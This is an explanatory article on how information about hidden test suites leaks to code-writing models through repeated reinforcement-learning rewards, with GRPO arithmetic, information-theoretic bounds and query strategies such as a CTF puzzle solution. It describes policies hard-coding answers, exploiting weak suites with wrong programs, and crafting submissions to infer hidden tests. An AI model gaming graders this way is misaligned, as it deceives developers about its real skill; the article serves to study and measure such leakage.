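# How Hidden Tests Leak Through Repeated Rewards in Reinforcement Learning

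## What does it mean for hidden tests to leak through a reward?

Reinforcement learning trains a model by letting it act, scoring the result, and adjusting the model so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely. Programs are easy to score because a computer can run them on a set of test inputs and compare the results with the expected outputs. The model in training, which researchers call the policy, gets the text of the problem but not the tests. The tests return only one number per program, the reward.

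The score depends on the hidden tests, so it carries some information about them. One score carries very little, but many training runs go through the same problems several times, with new attempts each time, and the scores for each problem accumulate. Hidden tests leak through the reward when training on these scores alone makes the policy fit those particular tests better than it fits the task they stand for.

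Programming contests used hidden tests before this kind of training existed. The problem statement shows an example or two, and the judge keeps the other tests hidden. *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode* (2022), which describes DeepMind's system for contest problems, kept that arrangement and limited the system to 10 submissions per problem, partly to stop it from exploiting the metric by running many programs against the hidden tests. A training run has no such limit, and every attempt counts as a submission.

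### The training loop

In our running example, the policy must write a program that reads a list of integers and prints the largest sum of any non-empty stretch of neighbouring numbers. For the list 3, −5, 4, 2, the answer is 6. The problem has 20 hidden tests, each a list with its correct answer.

When the problem comes up in training, the policy writes 16 programs for it, each called a rollout. A sandbox runs every program on the 20 tests and returns a score. With a pass/fail reward, a program earns 1 if it passes all 20 tests and 0 otherwise. With a fractional reward, it earns the share of tests it passed, so a program that fails one test gets 0.95 instead of 0. *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on a family of open language models, describes experiments with both.

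The policy does not read its scores. A training algorithm uses them to change the policy's weights, the numbers that determine what it writes. A common choice is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeek-AI (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, used to train its reasoning models. GRPO compares each rollout with the other rollouts for the same problem and gives it an advantage:

advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

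Suppose 4 of the 16 programs pass. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each passing program gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each failing one about −0.58. The algorithm makes the text of the passing programs more likely and that of the failing ones less likely, in proportion to those numbers. If only one program passes, its advantage is about +3.87, so a program that passes by luck is strongly reinforced. *Olmo 3* leaves out the division by the standard deviation, which gives a lone passing program +0.94 and each of four passing programs +0.75.

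If all 16 programs pass, or all 16 fail under a pass/fail reward, every reward equals the average and every advantage is zero. *Klear-Reasoner* (2025), a study that includes reinforcement learning on code, notes that such groups provide no learning signal, and *Olmo 3* removes them from the batch. The transcript, the full record of scores, can therefore contain more information than the policy learns. For example, 16 zeros show that none of these programs passes the suite, but no gradient carries that information into the weights. A fractional reward produces fewer groups with no signal, since 16 failing programs will rarely all pass the same number of tests.

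A problem that has stopped producing a gradient can also start producing one again. In *Learning to Solve, Forgetting to Retain*, Qin, Yang and colleagues (2026) went back to problems on which every rollout had once been correct. In 269 of 1,275 such reviews (about 21%), the new group of rollouts contained both right and wrong answers, so the problem produced a gradient again. Updates from other problems had changed the policy in the meantime. The training problems combined images and text, but the mechanism does not depend on the subject.

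An epoch is one pass through all the training problems. In the next epoch, the example problem appears again with the same 20 tests, and a slightly different policy writes 16 new programs. After 10 epochs, the suite has produced 160 scores.

Of the numbers above, 160 scores is on the high side and 20 tests is ordinary. DeepSeek-AI also sampled 16 answers per question, but trained DeepSeek-R1-Zero for only 1.6 epochs, or about 26 scores per question on average. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) describes a run with 8 attempts per problem and a little over 13 epochs, or about 106 scores, though these came from a proof checker rather than a test suite. The size of test suites varies far more. The training problems behind AlphaCode had 14.8 hidden tests on average before its developers generated more. In the 7,436-problem training set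 of *Beyond Binary* (2026), the count runs from 6 to 1,440, and about 11% of the problems have ten tests or fewer.

### What a policy can pick up about a suite

The most literal thing a policy can learn is a particular expected output. Its program could contain a table of answers, with 41 for one list and −3 for another. In the running example, the policy would have to guess both a hidden list and its answer, which is very unlikely to happen by chance. Guessing is much easier when the answer is YES or NO. For validation and testing, the AlphaCode developers kept only problems whose hidden or generated tests include at least two different outputs, so that a program printing a constant could not pass.

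Policies do write such tables, at least for the examples they can see. *X-Coder* (2026) examined 700 programs from its trained model and found 56 that hard-coded sample answers and four that printed a constant or some other degenerate guess. Of these 60 programs, 59 failed all the hidden tests, and the one that passed also contained a correct algorithm. Hard-coding therefore earns no reward until the table contains the hidden tests' answers. The section "How could a learner work out the tests from scores alone?" discusses whether a policy could get those answers from scores alone.

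A policy can also learn wrong programs that pass the test suite. In the running example, a program might start with a best sum of 0 and replace it whenever it finds a larger one. This program wrongly prints 0 for a list of only negative numbers. If none of the 20 tests has such a list, the program is a false positive that passes every test and earns the full reward. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, stresses that this kind of error does not average out over training as random noise would, because a fixed suite accepts the same wrong program every time it appears. GRPO does not correct the error, because a false positive and a correct program in the same group get the same advantage.

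Test suites with too few tests accept many wrong programs. The AlphaCode team took 50 problems for which one of its models had written programs that passed the original tests, checked one passing program per problem by hand, and found that 62% were wrong. The figure fell to 4% after the team generated many more tests and dropped the problems with too few.

A reward can also leak the habits of whoever wrote the tests. If an author never uses a list longer than a few hundred numbers, a slow program that tries every possible stretch will pass, and the reward does not push the policy toward a fast one. Such habits can arise by accident. Codeforces does not display a test in full when it is longer than about 400 characters, so a suite that someone copies from the contest site will lack the big inputs. Even in AlphaCode's improved dataset, 46% of the accepted programs in the hand check were wrong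 or too slow. Automatically generated tests can follow patterns too. *Robust Code RL via Faulty-Code-Driven Test case Synthesis and Dense Reward Shaping* (2026) reports that the roughly 100 generated tests per problem in CodeContests+, a widely used collection, are markedly alike.

A test generator's habits carry over from problem to problem, unlike expected outputs and false positives. If one generator wrote the tests for 10,000 problems, the policy gets evidence about that generator's habits from all 10,000, even if it never sees the same problem twice. The 160 scores in the running example measure only the policy's exposure to one test suite, not its exposure to the generator that wrote it.

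### Why rising reward is not the measure

This leakage is hard to spot because the policy also learns to program from the same scores. Suppose that one of the 20 tests does have a list of only negative numbers. The program that starts from 0 now fails, so its probability falls and the policy moves towards programs that handle negative lists properly. The policy has learned both that the suite contains such a test and how to solve the problem, and the reward would rise with either kind of learning.

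Zhang's experiment shows that a higher training reward doesn't necessarily mean a more skilled model. One set of runs trained on 250 short Python tasks with their original tests, about three per task, and a matching set trained on the same tasks with about a hundred generated tests each. The runs with fewer tests earned 8.37 points more training reward. On tasks outside training, scored by the generated tests, the two sets ended only 0.20 points apart, a difference that could easily be noise. Both sets improved on the untrained model, so some of the reward reflected real learning, but some reflected no measurable skill, and nobody could have distinguished the two from the reward alone.

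What can separate them is a second suite for the same problems. Fresh tests are new tests that someone writes or generates in the same way as the training tests and that never produce a reward. The fresh-test gap is then

gap = pass rate on the tests used for reward − pass rate on fresh tests for the same problems

Say that the share of rollouts passing the whole suite in the running example rises from 30% to 90% over ten epochs, and that 75% of the final rollouts pass 20 fresh tests. The gap is 15 points. The policy improved a great deal, and 15 points of its apparent success belong to these 20 tests and no others. (The fresh suite needs 20 tests too, because passing all of 40 is harder than passing all of 20.)

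The definition requires both suites to be made "in the same way" so that a gap between them can be attributed to training. Before training, the policy has no connection with either suite, so if both come from the same process the expected gap is zero, and any gap that appears later must come from training on one and not the other. A stricter second suite can produce a gap without any leak. Zhang's generated tests were far more numerous than the originals and came from a different process, and the share of rewarded programs that failed them was already near its long-run level in the first training steps. That early failure rate shows that the original suite was weak, but it is not evidence of a leak. The two suites must also be filtered in the same way. *Olmo 3* discarded generated tests that its own generated solutions failed, so fresh tests for such a suite would have to go through the same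 filter.

*OWE-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of engineering tasks, also warns that a gap in reward between practice and hidden cases can come from harder hidden cases, a deliberate shift between the two sets, or noise. To correct for this, it runs a fixed reference design on both sets and subtracts that design's gap. On a task about multistorey concrete buildings, the AI agents' gap exceeded that of the best-known designs by 0.107, but about half of that excess was associated with building size, which counts for more in the hidden set.

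The gap also describes averages rather than individual programs. *Countdown-Code* (2026), a testbed for models that game their rewards, notes that a program which passes visible tests and fails hidden ones may just have a bug, so the result doesn't prove gaming. Over all rollouts, such bugs cancel out because they are as likely to fail a reward test as a fresh one. But if we look only at programs that passed the reward tests, some will fail fresh tests even when nothing has leaked.

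Researchers have measured similar gaps for years, mostly with visible tests. *High-Quality Automated Program Repair*, a 2021 study of tools that patch faulty code until its developers' tests pass, found that between 13.8% and 41.6% of the patches from four tools passed every test in an independent suite. *SpecBench* (2026) found that coding agents built on weak and strong models alike scored near the maximum on visible tests, but their scores on held-out tests differed. A policy that sees only scores has much less information, so these figures should not be applied to hidden tests.

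The fresh-test gap does not show when a policy has learned the test author's habits, because fresh tests from the same author share those habits and the policy will do well on them too. For example, *EvilGenie* (2025), another benchmark for reward gaming, reports three cases in which badly distributed tests let a coding agent pass both the visible and the held-out sets with a heuristic that did not solve the problem in general. Only tests from a different source would catch this, but then differences in difficulty would again affect the gap. The fresh-test gap is still the better definition because it isolates what the policy learned about the particular tests that scored it, but a gap of zero does not prove that the suite is sound.

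### Other routes, and the other holdout

Reading or editing the test files is a different failure because the information does not come through the reward. Developers can block it directly. For example, *CUA-SWE* (2026) rejects any change to protected evaluator files.

Tests can also get into the training text. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) describes a task that asks for a four-part chorale and does not mention vocal ranges. When the researchers had the model Kimi K3.1 Pro list its instructions, it gave all four ranges that the hidden tests check. An automatic judge found apparent hidden rules like these in 34 of 66 tasks, compared with 6 for the model's predecessor. The researchers take this as a sign that test content had entered the training data. That seems more likely than a leak through the reward, since a reward contains no text, but the output alone cannot prove how the model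 learned the ranges.

Leakage about one problem's tests is also distinct from leakage about a holdout of whole problems. Developers save copies of the policy during training, called checkpoints, and choose among them by their success on validation problems, which never produce a training reward. *Credit Where It Matters* (2026) does this for agents that work in a computer terminal, keeping the checkpoint with the highest validation score and reporting results on separate benchmarks. Choosing a checkpoint this way still leaks information about the validation problems, because the winner may owe part of its lead to luck on them. Detecting that luck requires fresh problems rather than fresh tests for the training problems.

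According to *Fork Where the Model Changes Its Mind* (2026), most papers on this kind of training do not state how they chose their checkpoint. In its own results, taking the best checkpoint instead of the one at a fixed training budget raised the average score by 1.98 points for the baseline methods and 1.71 points for the new ones. Some of that gain will come from real differences in quality between checkpoints.

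## How much information can rewards carry?

In the running example, the policy receives 160 scores for one problem. Information theory limits how much those scores can reveal about the 20 hidden tests, whatever the training algorithm does with them. This limit can rule out rewards as the source of something a policy knows, but it cannot confirm that they were the source.

### Entropy and mutual information

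Entropy measures uncertainty in bits. A fair coin toss has an entropy of one bit, and the answer to a yes/no question removes at most that much uncertainty on average. For a quantity X that takes each value x with probability p(x), the entropy is

H(X) = − Σ p(x) log2 p(x)

A pass/fail reward has only two values. If it equals 1 with probability p, the formula becomes

H(p) = −p log2 p − (1 − p) log2(1 − p)

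This entropy is 1 bit at p = 0.5 and falls towards 0 as p nears 0 or 1, because a nearly certain result carries little information. *Rollout Pass-Rate Control* (2026), a study of training with pass/fail rewards, gives the values for groups of eight rollouts: 1 bit per rollout if four pass, about 0.81 if two pass and about 0.54 if one passes. At a 5% pass rate, the entropy is about 0.29 bits.

These figures are averages over passes and failures. At a 5% pass rate, a pass carries log2(1/0.05), or about 4.3 bits, and a failure carries only 0.07 bits. A single pass can therefore reveal more than one bit, but failures are so much more common that the average is 0.29 bits.

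Mutual information measures how much one quantity reveals about another. Writing S for the suite of hidden tests and R for the reward of a given program, it is

I(S; R) = H(S) − H(S | R) = H(R) − H(R | S)

Here H(S | R) is the uncertainty about the suite that remains once the reward is known. The second form is easier to use. The program and the suite together determine the reward, so H(R | S) is zero and the reward reveals as much information about the suite as the reward's entropy. If the sandbox sometimes times out at random, part of the reward is noise and it reveals less. A pass/fail reward therefore reveals at most H(p) bits on average, which is never more than 1.

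Even H(p) is usually too high a ceiling if p is just the policy's pass rate. Suppose eight of the 16 programs crash on their first line and the other eight are correct. The 50% pass rate gives a ceiling of 16 bits for the group, but a competent programmer could predict all 16 scores by reading the code, so the scores reveal nothing about the tests.

Finer rewards have higher ceilings. With T tests, a fractional reward can take T + 1 values, from no tests passed to all of them, so it carries at most log2(T + 1) bits. A full list of which tests passed can take 2^T values and carries at most T bits. For the 20 tests of the running example:

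| Feedback on one program | Possible values | Ceiling per program | Ceiling for 160 programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass/fail reward | 2 | 1 bit | 160 bits |
| Fractional reward | 21 | 4.39 bits | 703 bits |
| List of results | 1,048,576 | 20 bits | 3,200 bits |

A fractional reward carries 4.39 bits only if all 21 values are equally likely, which they rarely are. If half the programs pass every test, 30% fail exactly one and 20% fail them all, the reward has an entropy of about 1.5 bits. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025) notes that a 32-bit reward would raise the theoretical ceiling to 32 bits, but doubts that a model could extract more than a few useful ones. With 20 tests, storing the reward with more digits adds no information, because there are still only 21 possible fractions.

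### From the scores to the weights

A policy keeps what it has learned in its weights, so the ceiling has to apply to them too. The data-processing inequality provides this step. If the weights W depend on the suite only through the scores R, then

I(S; W) ≤ I(S; R)

Processing data cannot add information about its source. In the training loop, the tests determine the scores, the scores determine the advantages, and the advantages change the weights. The weights therefore cannot hold more information about the tests than the scores carried.

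A binary reward can shift billions of weights and still carry little information about the tests, because it only determines how far the weights move along the program's gradient, and whether forwards or backwards. The text of the program determines the gradient's direction, and the policy wrote that text without seeing the tests.

GRPO complicates the count slightly because it calculates each advantage from the whole group's rewards. An advantage of +1.73 shows that the program passed and that exactly 4 of the 16 programs did, so a single advantage can carry more than one bit. But GRPO computes all 16 advantages from 16 one-bit rewards, so the group carries at most 16 bits.

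The ceiling also applies over many epochs of training. In the second epoch, the policy writes programs that already depend on the scores from the first. Choosing programs this way can extract more information, but only up to the same ceiling. The information in a series of scores is the sum of what each score adds to the earlier ones, and a pass/fail score never adds more than one bit on average. It adds nothing if the policy has submitted the same program before.

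The inequality assumes that information about the tests reaches the weights only through the scores, so it does not limit what a model learned from test content in its training text. Scores on other problems can also carry information about a suite, because suites from one generator share patterns. With 10,000 problems, the limit for the whole run is 1.6 million bits, and the limit of 160 bits per suite holds only if the suites have nothing in common.

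Picking the best of several finished runs by score adds a little more information about the checker. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026), a study of training with random rewards, proves that choosing among N candidates adds at most log2 N bits, or three bits for eight runs. This holds even if the runs were trained on random rewards, which taught the model nothing about the checker. The bound covers only the choice, so publishing the runs' full scores could reveal more.

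### What 160 bits could hold

The 160 scores in the running example carry at most 160 bits. If the pass rate stays at 5%, the maximum is 160 × 0.286, or about 46 bits. If it rises evenly from 30% to 90% over the ten epochs, the maximum is about 137 bits.

Suppose the policy knew the 20 hidden inputs and lacked only the expected outputs. If each output is YES or NO with equal odds, the answers contain 20 bits, and even the 46-bit ceiling exceeds that. If each output is equally likely to be any 32-bit number, the answers contain 640 bits. There are at most 2^160 transcripts of 160 pass/fail scores, so a learner's chance of naming all 20 numbers is at most 2^160 / 2^640, or 2^−480. The scores could convey at most five of the numbers in full, and a program with five right answers out of 20 still earns a pass/fail reward of 0.

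With a fractional reward, the ceiling is 703 bits. That is more than the 640 bits needed for a complete table of answers, so counting bits no longer rules one out. The next section covers whether any strategy could build one.

Prior knowledge changes both sides of this comparison. Arbitrary 32-bit outputs are an extreme case. If each of the 20 answers in the running example could be any of 1,000 equally likely values, together they would contain about 199 bits. For a policy that can already solve the problem, the answers contain no new information, because the policy can compute each one from its input. It only lacks knowledge of which inputs the author chose.

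It will often have a good guess about those too. A model that has read thousands of contest problems may expect the suite to include a list with one element, a very long list and a list of only negative numbers. If it is 95% sure of the last one, only 0.29 bits of uncertainty remain about it. The policy then has less to learn, but the rewards also carry less information, because the policy can predict more of them.

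The amount of information also depends on which programs the policy writes, because only programs that work on some inputs and fail on others reveal what the suite contains. For example, the program from the previous section that starts with a best sum of 0 fails on lists of only negative numbers, so its score shows whether the suite includes such a list.

That answer carries at most one bit on average, yet it determines whether the policy ends up with a correct program or a false positive. *Probe with Participation Trophies* similarly warns, alongside its proof, that one bit can be enough to choose between a perfect candidate and a poor one. A limit of 46 or 160 bits therefore prevents a policy from copying a suite with long, unpredictable answers, but still lets it learn a lot about where a suite is weak.

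### The claim of one bit per episode

The best-known use of this argument is in *LoRA Without Regret* (2025), an article by the AI company Thinking Machines about low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a way to train models with fewer computing resources. LoRA leaves a model's original weights unchanged and trains a small set of extra ones, called an adapter, whose size depends on a number called the rank. The article tries to explain why, in its reinforcement learning experiments on mathematics, even the smallest adapter, of rank 1, worked as well as training all the weights.

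This is because the training gives the model very little to store. Supervised training, in which a model learns to reproduce a given text, provides more bits the longer the text is. An episode is the same as a rollout, one attempt and its reward. Training on a single final reward provides O(1) bits per episode, a constant that doesn't depend on the length of the attempt or the size of the model. The derivation uses the data-processing inequality as above, with an unknown reward function in place of the hidden tests.

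Thinking Machines trained Llama-3.1-8B on about 10,000 problems from MATH, a collection of competition problems, with 32 samples per problem. At one bit per sample, the rewards supplied about 320,000 bits. A rank-1 adapter for this model has about 3 million parameters, more than enough to store that much information. At the same rate, DeepSeek-R1-Zero's 5.3 million training episodes supplied 5.3 million bits.

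The MATH figure is probably several times too high, even as an upper bound. It assumes that every sample provides a full bit, which would require a pass rate of 50%. If each problem has a single right answer, at most one of 32 different answers can be right. That leaves 33 possible outcomes, or about 5 bits per problem instead of 32, and the total would then be about 50,000 bits. This correction strengthens the point about adapters, but it doesn't apply to code, where many different programs can pass the same suite and wrong programs can fail for different reasons.

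Thinking Machines describes one bit per episode as an upper bound that may apply only to policy-gradient methods, which include GRPO. It adds that an algorithm that also learned to predict what it observes during an episode could take in much more, while a policy that never earns a reward gets zero bits and learns nothing.

### If there are so few bits, why does the training work?

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative essay compares this count with pretraining, in which a model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a large body of text. It estimates that a model gains about 3 bits per token late in pretraining, but less than 1 bit per 10,000 tokens when it trains on long chains of reasoning with a pass/fail reward. Yet reinforcement learning has produced large gains in mathematics and programming. The essay's best guess is that these gains are deep but narrow.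 It also warns that a limit on the information delivered does not show how much of it a model absorbs. *Verification with Transfer* (2026), a theoretical paper on checked answers, likewise distinguishes the information a learner receives from the information it can use. A learner may have all the scores it needs to work out a test and still be unable to do so.

*How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026), an essay that its author labels speculative, gives a more detailed answer. It accepts the bit count but argues that some bits are more useful than others. Most of what a model learns from predicting text is irrelevant to whether it can finish a particular task, while a reward carries information only about that. A few relevant bits can therefore change a model's behaviour quickly, sometimes within ten training steps. The essay adds that this works only if the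 starting model is already close to success. Learning a language from scratch would take far more bits than rewards can supply.

The essay supports this by reporting that training a model to imitate its own successful attempts works less well than reinforcement learning, even though this supervised training provides a signal on every token. That counts against judging a method by its bits per token, but not against the limit on how much information a model can get about hidden tests. The model wrote the attempts itself, and the tests only determined which ones to keep, so imitation provides no more information about the tests than the scores contained.

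The argument also assumes, as the essay states in a footnote, that the reward measures exactly what the developer wants. If a hidden test suite has a gap, well-aimed rewards push the policy towards exploiting it just as efficiently as they would push it towards the intended behaviour.

An experiment suggests that a few bits of information can improve a model substantially. In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train a 7-billion-parameter model on GSM8K, a set of 7,500 school-level word problems, while changing only 13 numbers. Accuracy on separate problems rose from 76% to 91%. Supervised training of the same 13 numbers reached 83%.

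Those 13 numbers take up 26 bytes, or 208 bits. With four samples per problem and three epochs, the run produced 90,000 rewards, so training had to discard almost everything in the transcript. The update holds less than 0.03 bits for each of the 7,500 problems, so the gain cannot come from memorized answers. It could not store details of thousands of test suites either, although it might be able to store one pattern that the suites share.

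Morris and colleagues suggest that the model already had the knowledge and only had to change its style, for example by writing longer solutions. They tested only mathematics, and they note that models of this family may have seen similar problems in pretraining. The size of the gain is also uncertain, because another table in the paper, with a baseline from earlier work, lists 88.2% for the same untrained model, which would make the improvement much smaller.

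### Two small experiments

*Empirically Validating the Information-Theoretic Gap Between SL and RL*, a blog post, describes 60 runs in which small neural networks had to memorise one random number between 1 and N. Networks given the number learned it in 2 episodes. Networks given only "right" or "wrong" as feedback needed 19 episodes for N = 10, 129 for N = 100 and 599 for N = 500. The post concludes that these results validate the theory.

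These results are consistent with the ceiling but hardly test it. At one bit per episode, 9 episodes would be enough to find a number between 1 and 500, because each answer could halve the range. These networks could only test one number at a time, which yields about 0.02 bits when 500 candidates are equally likely. That restriction slowed them down, and the one-bit limit never came into play. Blind guessing with repeats would take N attempts on average, so the networks did worse than chance at all three sizes, although the post describes them as slightly better than random search. They did even worse with a reward for coming close, which carries more bits, taking 7,004 episodes for N = 10 and not succeeding within 10,000 for the larger sizes. The experiment covered one task, three sizes and very simple networks, so it provides little evidence about language models. The attempt to repeat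 it with a language model failed, as only 3 of 120 runs learned the number.

Gernitis (2026), in *Does LoRA Rank Requirement Scale with Reward Density?*, a Stanford course report, tested a different prediction, that rewards carrying more information should require larger adapters if information limits this kind of training. Gernitis trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model on MATH with one reward per answer, one per reasoning step or one per token, and tried five adapter sizes as well as full training. The smallest adapter did about as well as full training with each reward, but stability differed between rewards. With a reward for every step, the model learned to write more and more steps until it stopped giving an answer, and its accuracy fell to zero. Gernitis concludes that optimisation limits the training, rather than information.

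The evidence for that conclusion is thin. Each run with one reward per answer had 100 steps of 16 rollouts, so it supplied at most 1,600 bits. The smallest adapter could hold that many, so the bit count predicts the same result. The two denser rewards provide a better test, but they were tested on only one small model, with three runs per setting and 100 test problems. Gernitis puts the noise from that number of problems at about 5 percentage points. With one reward per answer, the smallest adapter averaged 55.0% and the second-smallest 46.7%. More capacity cannot explain that drop, which gives some idea of how noisy the comparison is. The report may still be right that developers should worry about the shape of a reward before the size of an adapter. However, it does not measure what a policy has learned about its checker, and the upper limit on that information applies whichever adapter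 the developer picks.

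## How could a learner work out the tests from scores alone?

An upper bound on how much information the scores can reveal does not establish that any search could extract that much. A learner that writes each program to find out something specific about the tests can get surprisingly close to the bound in some cases. A policy trained with gradient updates does not choose its programs for that purpose, so it usually learns much less from the same number of scores.

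### Programs as questions

Suppose a programming course has an exercise to square a whole number. An automatic grader hides its tests, reports how many each submission passed and accepts any number of submissions. A student who already has a correct solution can submit a function that returns n² if n is 0 and n + 1 otherwise. For whole numbers, n + 1 never equals n², so this function passes a test only if the input is 0. If the grader has one test and reports 0 out of 1, the student knows that the input is not 0.

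A learner can find a hidden input by using each submission to test whether the input is above some threshold. Each answer can halve the remaining range, so 32 submissions are enough to find any 32-bit number. This is much faster than trying every number in turn. The method also works with several tests. If two of five inputs are greater than 1 and only one is greater than 2, one of the inputs is exactly 2. If the larger one is greater than 8 but not greater than 16, a few more submissions will find it.

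Better security around the grader would not prevent this, because the student uses the grader only as intended, by submitting code, receiving a score and trying again. But the student does need a correct solution, because the branch meant to pass has to contain the right answer.

With a pass/fail reward, a program earns 1 only if it is right on every test. A student can still make a correct program wrong for inputs with some property, and the score will show whether any test has that property. This is enough to find the largest input by repeatedly halving the range of possible values, then the next largest, and so on. For 50 different 32-bit numbers, this takes at most 1,600 submissions.

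### A million tries or 31

Suppose a learner cannot solve the problem and has to guess the expected outputs. There are 10 tests with four possible answers each, A to D, and the learner can write a program that tells the 10 inputs apart. Its program is effectively a table of 10 answers, one for each input, and there are 4^10, or 1,048,576, possible tables.

Under a pass/fail reward, only one table receives a reward. Random guessing takes about a million tries on average, and a learner that never repeats a guess needs about half as many. Planning cannot improve on that, because each failure rules out only one table.

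A count of passed tests makes the search easy. The learner submits A for every test and gets, say, 3. It then changes the first answer to B. If the count rises to 4, B is right, and if it falls to 2, A was right. If the count stays at 3, the learner tries C and then D. Each test needs at most three changes, so the whole table takes at most 31 submissions including the first. (The learner can also infer D once the other three are out, which reduces this to 21 submissions plus one for the finished table.)

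Working out the tests from scores alone is a version of the board game Mastermind, in which one player guesses a hidden row of colours. *Mastermind with a Linear Number of Queries* (2020) defines the variant that matches a fractional reward, black-peg Mastermind, in which the only feedback is the number of correct positions. For n positions and k colours, *Optimal schemes for combinatorial query problems with integer feedback* (2022) proves that on the order of n log k / log n guesses are enough, as long as k is sufficiently small compared with n. The hidden row contains n log2 k bits and each count carries at most log2(n + 1), so the best strategies use a number of guesses within a constant factor of the minimum possible.

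*Formalizing Learning from Language Feedback with Provable Guarantees* (Xu, Nie and colleagues, 2026) finds a similar gap for a learner that must discover a hidden sequence of L steps with |S| options for each. Its measure of difficulty grows as |S|^L if the learner is told only whether the whole sequence is right, but as |S| × L if it is also told where the first mistake is. With four options and 10 steps, that is about a million against 40. These figures are orders of magnitude, not exact numbers of tries, but a direct count for the 10 tests agrees with them. If the grader names the first failed test, the learner can work out the table in at most 31 submissions, because it can be wrong at most three times per test.

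All of this depends on each test having few possible answers. The previous section left open whether a fractional reward could reveal 20 arbitrary 32-bit outputs in 160 tries, since the rewards could carry up to 703 bits and the table contains 640. It could not, because each program proposes only one answer per test, so 160 programs can try at most 160 of the 4.3 billion possible answers to each test. The chance of getting even one of the 20 answers right is below one in a million.

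### A puzzle with 50 secret numbers

BlindCoder, a puzzle from the 2020 security contest TSG CTF, shows how much a skilled contestant can learn from counts. A server held 50 secret 32-bit integers and accepted up to 1,000 formulas. For each formula, it returned the number of integers for which the formula gave the correct last digit. Contestants had a correct program from the start, since anyone can compute a last digit. *BlindCoder writeup (En)* explains that if a formula gives the last digit when an integer meets some condition and −1 otherwise, the count is the number of secret integers that meet the condition.

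A learner could not have identified the secret numbers from 1,000 yes/no answers, which carry at most 1,000 bits. Fifty different, unordered 32-bit numbers contain about 1,386 bits. Plain binary search would also need more than 1,000 queries, even if each answer were a count. In the write-up, about 71 queries first divide the full range into intervals with one secret number each. Each interval is about 2^26 long, so halving all 50 of them down to a single number takes 26 × 50, or 1,300, further queries. With only one secret number in each interval, an ordinary halving question has only two possible answers, so a count gives no more information than a yes or no.

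The solution is to ask about two intervals at once. Each query covers the lower half of both intervals, and the answer is the number of hidden numbers in those halves. An answer of 0 or 2 shows which half each number is in. An answer of 1 means that one number is in a lower half and the other in an upper half, so locating one later will also locate the other. The team perfectblue kept a list of these linked pairs and resolved them as it went. The answers 0, 1 and 2 have probabilities of 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4, which gives 1.5 bits per query and reduces the 1,300 queries to about 867. Together with the first 71 queries, that is within the limit.

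*TSGCTF 2020 BlindCoder Writeup* adds a third interval to the follow-up query after an answer of 1, so that all four possible answers mean something different. This raises the average to 5/3 bits per query, or about 780 queries for the same stage. Both methods rely on a record of every earlier answer and queries designed to make the next answer as unpredictable as possible.

### Why a policy is a poor questioner

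GRPO samples its programs from the current policy. It doesn't keep a list of the test suites that are still possible or look for a program that would split them evenly. Many of the 16 programs may also be near-copies of one another, in which case their scores provide mostly the same information.

The update also discourages programs whose scores would help identify the tests. Suppose the policy happened to write the function that is right only when n is greater than 1. The student could learn something about the tests from its score of 2 out of 5, but in a GRPO group with correct programs that score is below average, so the update makes the policy less likely to write the function again.

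Learning algorithms much more careful than GRPO have this problem too. *Learning to Optimize via Information-Directed Sampling* (2014) describes a choice among K options, only one of which gives the full reward. An extra action never gives the full reward, but the reward it does give identifies the right option. Two standard algorithms, Thompson sampling and upper confidence bounds, never take the extra action because they only try actions that might be the best, so they go through the options one at a time. In a second example with d possibilities, they need up to d tries, while a learner that also considers how much each action would reveal needs log2 d, or 20 tries for about a million possibilities. *Reinforcement Learning, Bit by Bit* (2021) simulated Thompson sampling on a similar problem and found the same kind of gap.

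Under a pass/fail reward, GRPO also has to pass once before it can learn to pass. If each program passes with probability p, a group of G programs contains both passes and failures with probability

s = 1 − p^G − (1 − p)^G

and *Learning to Hint for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that this is about G × p when p is small. For blind guesses at the 10-test table, a group of 16 has about one chance in 65,536 of producing any gradient. Over ten epochs, the chance is about one in 6,550. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, describes a run on a task far beyond the model's ability, in which the reward stayed at exactly zero for 156 steps.

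Prakash and Buvanesh (2025), in *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, tested whether better algorithms could get past this barrier. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model to find a path through a graph with ten branches of ten nodes, a task it never got right at first. A plain GRPO variant failed, and so did three methods meant to help with rare rewards. When they mixed in smaller graphs, with five branches of five nodes, the model eventually learned to solve the large ones with the plain variant. Practice on other problems may therefore lead a policy to its first pass on a hidden test suite it has never passed.

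The barrier arises partly because GRPO compares each rollout with its group's average. In *Gradient Starvation in Binary-Reward GRPO*, Nie, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained a 9-billion-parameter model on school mathematics with groups of four. In one logged run, 54.75% of the groups were all wrong and 14.5% all right, so the model learned nothing from more than two thirds of them. The researchers then gave every right answer an advantage of +1 and every wrong one −1, regardless of the other answers in the group. Average accuracy reached 73.8%, compared with 28.4% for the group-average method and 25.5% before training. With groups of eight, the gap was smaller, at 85.8% against 81.7%.

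A policy can learn from groups in which everything fails, but this would not help it find the table. Nie and colleagues prove that the average update from such groups is proportional to the gradient of p. That gradient equals p times the gradient of log p, so when p is one in a million, the useful part of the update is tiny too. Each update makes the programs that just failed less likely but gives the policy almost no information about which programs to try instead.

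A cleverer learner would not do much better either if the reward is all or nothing. In *Post-Training with Policy Gradients*, Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu (2026) study a simplified language model that must produce one correct sequence of N tokens, each chosen from k. The number of rewards it needs grows with 1/α, where α is the starting model's chance of producing the right sequence, and can reach the order of k^N. They prove that in the worst case no learner does much better, even one that uses earlier rewards to choose its next query. If the reward also checks each partial sequence, the worst case falls to the order of N × k. They assume a single right response, which fits a table of answers well but fits programs badly, because many different programs can solve the same problem.

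The policy's lack of planning matters less when the reward is fractional. In the 10-test example, each right answer adds 0.1 to the reward whatever the other nine answers are, so tables with that answer tend to score above the group average. The gradient should then push towards the right answer for every test at once. Training would need more tries than the 31-step search, because changes in the other answers add noise, but it would move towards the same answers. The section "How fine-grained should the reward be?" covers what happens in practice.

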